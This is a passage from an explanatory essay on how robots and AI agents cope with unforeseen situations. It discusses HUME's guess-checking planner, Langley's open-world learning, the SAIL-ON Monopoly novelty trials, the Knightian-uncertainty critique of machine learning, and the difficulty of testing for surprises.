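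One request was for a zero-sugar drink. The robot first guessed that it was in the fridge, where it picked up a can and turned it in front of the camera to photograph four sides. The can was the ordinary version. The robot carried it to the kitchen island, found another can there, and had to put the first one down to free its only hand. The second can was zero-sugar.

### What checking the guesses achieved

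Xiao and colleagues tested HUME in three settings. In a simulated world of blocks, the robot had to discover what appliances did, with the labels removed from half of them. In simulated homes, it carried out eight tasks in five houses, three times each. In a real home, a wheeled robot with one arm attempted five tasks, also three times each. The researchers compared a conventional planning program with a language model that wrote plans directly. Each worked without guesses, with guesses that it treated as facts, or with guesses that it had to check.

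| Setting | Planner | No guesses | Guesses treated as facts | Guesses checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Conventional | 0% | 42% | 87% |
| Blocks | Language model | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| Simulated homes | Conventional | 0% | 65% | 82% |
| Simulated homes | Language model | 31% | 49% | 57% |
| Real home | Conventional | 0% | 27% | 93% |
| Real home | Language model | 27% | 27% | 87% |

We learn little from the zeros, because a conventional planner can't plan for a burger that isn't in its model. Comparing the last two columns is more informative. In the real home, checking raised the conventional planner's successes from 4 of 15 runs to 14. But the tasks favoured checking, because the researchers had set out look-alikes such as three similar cans and two remote controls. A robot that never checked would do better in a home with only one remote control.

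Wrong guesses made the robot travel further. The paper also reports a score that multiplies each success by the shortest path divided by the path taken. In the simulated homes, the conventional planner with checks scored 0.58 with a success rate of 0.82, so its successful runs were roughly 40% longer than necessary. In the real home, it scored 0.86 with a success rate of 0.93, so its detours were much smaller. The score doesn't count work other than travel, such as turning each can for the camera. In another task, the robot searched for a bowl in the wrong place, picked up the wrong bowl in the right place, then tried the wrong light switch before it finished.

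These success rates also measure planning more than physical skill, because the researchers let the robot retry failed movements, and they reset the scene by hand when it dropped something. Some of the remaining failures came from the checks. For example, the vision-language model could mistake a fish burger for a chicken one, and a poor grip could hide the red button on a remote control.

HUME's optimism is a more general weakness. HUME proposes the most likely missing fact but has no probabilities for weighing it against others, because Xiao and colleagues do not trust current language models to provide reliable ones. Suppose a cup has a 50% chance of being in a room 60 seconds away and a 40% chance of being in a cupboard 10 seconds away. Ignoring any further search if the cup is in neither place, searching the room first because it is more likely takes 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 65 seconds on average,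 while searching the cupboard first takes 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 46 seconds. *Tru-POMDP* (Tang et al., 2025) instead turns a language model's guesses into a belief over many possible scenes and goals, and updates it with Bayes' rule. Tang et al. report higher success rates than planners based on language models in simulated kitchens. Probabilities would also help with risks that HUME ignores, such as a door that can't be reopened from the other side.

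The glass door exposes a different limitation. HUME uses the instruction to identify what its model lacks. Xiao and colleagues assume that any missing concept appears there, but "take this parcel to room 12" doesn't mention a door. HUME is therefore much better at proposing and testing additions to its model than at detecting that one is needed.

### Changes that nobody announces

In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) considers a robot whose model works until the world changes without warning. The robot must work out from limited experience when the change happened and how to revise its knowledge to restore its performance. Langley calls this *open-world learning*. For example, an underwater vehicle built for coastal water may enter a region where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers and strong currents drag it off course.

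Langley divides the work among four components: one that performs the task, one that monitors for anomalies, one that diagnoses them and one that repairs the faulty knowledge. If a vehicle keeps veering to the right, the cause may be a cross current or a misaligned propeller. The diagnostic component has to choose between these before the repair component can revise the right part of the model. Relearning everything would be too slow, and most of the old knowledge still applies. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* offers one way to monitor learned skills. Its robot predicts each skill's effects along with its movements, so it can compare the predicted effects with what happens and replan if, say, it isn't holding the book it meant to pick up.

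The US defence research agency DARPA funded work on this problem in a programme called SAIL-ON. One of its tests used the board game Monopoly, as Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) describe in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three standard opponents. At some point, the evaluators changed the game, for instance by altering rents or the order of the properties, and kept the change for the remaining games. The competing teams didn't know which changes to expect.

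The evaluators measured how often each agent won before and after the change. They also counted the trials in which it detected the change without an earlier false alarm. The table gives some results for Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent, which did best on most measures, and for the best competitor on each measure.

| Change | Detected | Games won | Detected by best competitor | Games won by best competitor |
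|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | – | 64% |
| New classes of object or action, easy | 40% | 71% | 20% | 58% |
| New classes of object or action, hard | 48% | 29% | 24% | 43% |
| Changed attributes such as rent, hard | 75% | 62% | 20% | 46% |
| Changed positions or colour sets, hard | 32% | 82% | 20% | 68% |

The agent did not cope better with the changes it detected more often. It detected fewer than a third of the hard changes to positions and colour sets, yet it won slightly more games than before. It detected nearly half of the hard new classes but won only 29% of its games, when four equally good players would win 25% each. The agent's design may explain this difference. It chose moves with a formula containing quantities such as rents and dice probabilities, and read many of these directly from the game. It could therefore use a new value without recognising it as new, but the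 formula may not have covered a new kind of action. The evaluators kept the details of the changes secret, so this explanation remains a guess.

The programme's overall score for coping, *novelty reaction performance*, can hide such a collapse. It divides an agent's win rate after the change by the baseline agent's win rate before it. If the baseline won 25% of its games, an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 2.4, which is higher than the 2.0 scored by an agent that stays at 50%, although only the first was harmed by the change. Langley recommends plotting performance over time and marking each change, so that both the drop and the recovery are visible. *NovelGym* (2024) similarly tests an agent as soon as the change occurs and again after it has had time to adapt.

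A robot may also deserve credit for aborting its mission when it has good reason to. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives an agent 1 point if it understands the novelty and completes its mission, half a point if it understands the novelty well enough to justify aborting, and none if it fails. Under a win rate, a justified abort would count as a loss.

Monopoly is a mild test by the standards of robotics, because an agent can lose dozens of games while it adapts and always sees the board accurately. The results above also cover only three of the nine kinds of novelty that SAIL-ON distinguished. The others included changes in what an agent can do and in how things interact, which Langley expected to be harder than new categories or attributes. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues (2024) set a higher goal in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*,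 arguing that a fully developed system should become better at handling surprises after each one, as an immune system does.

### The case that machine learning leaves out the unforeseen

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field's mathematics steers researchers away from this problem. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the environment will be the same in use as in training. Supervised learning makes a similar assumption about its data, and Bayesian methods need a list of hypotheses before they can calculate anything. None of these can represent Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can measure. The paper quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who point out that nobody could have given a probability for the invention of the wheel beforehand, because describing it would have meant inventing it.

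On this view, better optimisation can make a robot more fragile, because the robot learns to depend on whatever was always true in training. After a million training runs in corridors without glass, a robot can learn to drive fast wherever its laser detects nothing. Lehman and colleagues compare this with the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007, which lenders helped cause by assuming that defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated.

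Evolution has no such model. It keeps producing varied organisms, each in effect a bet on what the future will be like, and the organisms that do badly die out. Lehman and colleagues call this "diversify-and-filter". They contrast it with the usual "anticipate-and-train", in which engineers collect all the problems they can think of and train one system to solve them. Their example is the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly. They thought it would be very ambitious to expect a self-driving car trained only in the United States to adapt as well to Britain without further training.

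The mussel example may make evolution look more reliable than it is, because we hear about the species that thrived and not about any that died in the same tanks. Evolution's record shows that some lineages survive great changes, but it gives much less reason to expect that a particular animal will, and a robot's owner cares about that particular robot. The criticism of machine learning's assumptions doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution, however, and it is consistent with what happened to the filters and planners whose models didn't include the true cause.

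### How much is really unforeseen?

One reply is that most surprises are new only to the robot's designer. Glass doors with push plates, for example, are common, and people have often described and photographed them. A model with broad enough training may therefore suggest the right explanation even if nobody on the design team thought of it. HUME is good recent evidence for this, because its language model suggested where to find burgers and how to heat them even though the researchers hadn't listed the answers. The kitchen results of Tang et al. also support this reply.

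Broad knowledge of what might be true doesn't give a robot equally broad physical skill. To teach HUME's robot to open and close fridges, cabinets and microwaves, Xiao and colleagues had to collect an average of 50 demonstrations per action, even though they started from π0.5, a model already trained on many robot tasks. π0.5 also did much worse after researchers moved a table.

Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) demonstrate the gap more simply in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*. They trained two standard programs on a regular pattern with a stretch missing. The average squared error was about 0.01 where the programs had training data and 0.29 to 0.42 in the missing stretch. They think a person would fill in that stretch easily. But one of the programs was a network with only four layers of 20 units, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models with broader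 training.

Fast adaptation may cover some of what broad training misses. In another demonstration, HUME had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds and guessed that each press of a button would add 10 seconds. When it saw that a press added only 5, it corrected its plan. The robot didn't need to know the number in advance, but it did need the right kind of rule, that every press adds the same amount. It didn't check again after the correction, so if the microwave had switched to steps of 10 seconds after reaching 30, eight presses would have given 50 seconds instead of 40. Lehman and colleagues could fairly say that the robot adapted only within a rule someone had foreseen.

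If their own alternative means filtering robots, it would require long trials in which serious accidents are allowed to happen. Suppose one design causes a serious accident every 100,000 hours and another every million. After 300,000 hours with each, the first will have caused three accidents on average and the second 0.3, which is barely enough to tell the designs apart. Simulated robots can crash without doing any damage, but only in the ways the simulator allows. Langley makes a similar objection to reinforcement learning, which takes millions of runs and so is impractical where no simulation is available.

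A robot can filter its guesses instead. Lehman and colleagues count science as a form of diversify-and-filter, and scientists can mostly discard theories without being harmed themselves. HUME does something similar when it tries one light switch and then the other. Its guesses are less varied than evolution's, because they all come from one language model and may share a blind spot. Xiao and colleagues suggest adding other sources, such as manuals, demonstrations and questions to people. Filtering guesses seems the most promising approach for robots, but it works only if the robot can test its guesses without doing harm and survives the surprise, which it may not if it reaches the glass door at full speed.

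### Testing for what nobody has thought of

Progress on any of this is hard to measure, because a designer who writes a surprise into a test has foreseen it. The SAIL-ON evaluators dealt with part of this problem by keeping their changes secret, so that the agent and its developers could not foresee them. *NovelCraft* (2022), a benchmark based on Minecraft, likewise defines novelty relative to an agent's prior experience.

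That definition is becoming harder to apply as training grows broader. Samothrakis and colleagues propose training an agent on chess, testing it on variants of chess, and then testing it on poker and backgammon. Backgammon is new to a program trained only on chess, but its rules are probably in a large language model's training data. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a related difficulty with AI systems that have internet access, which may succeed only because they found the answer online.

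A test of adaptation also needs changes that make the robot's usual solution fail. Langley notes that changing the colour of a landscape may have no effect on a robot that collects objects. A test of detection needs some changes that leave the usual solution working, because failure makes a change trivial to detect, as in the physical puzzles of *NovPhy* (2023).

Even when the novelties are kept secret, they are limited to what the testers can imagine and their software can represent. In the simulators that Langley recommends, researchers introduce a novelty by editing a file that describes the objects and processes, so they can only introduce novelties that the file can describe. The Monopoly evaluators, for example, could change the rent but couldn't simulate coffee spilling on the board. A good score therefore predicts success with other surprises only if they resemble the ones the testers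 wrote, which is the exchangeability assumption again.

Several independent teams could write the surprises, and the developers could prepare the robot using all but one team's. If the robot then handled 90% of the surprises it was prepared for and 60% of the held-out team's, the gap would roughly show how well its preparation carries over to new ones. The test would still miss surprises that none of the teams could imagine.

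The alternative is to test robots in real homes and streets. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* finds that such tests come closer to real use but are hard to reproduce, need expert judges and cannot cleanly rank competing systems. Comparing robots is harder still because one may meet a locked gate on a day when another meets nothing unusual. Researchers could send both through the same unfamiliar building under the same conditions, but the building stops being unfamiliar once the developers have studied the results.
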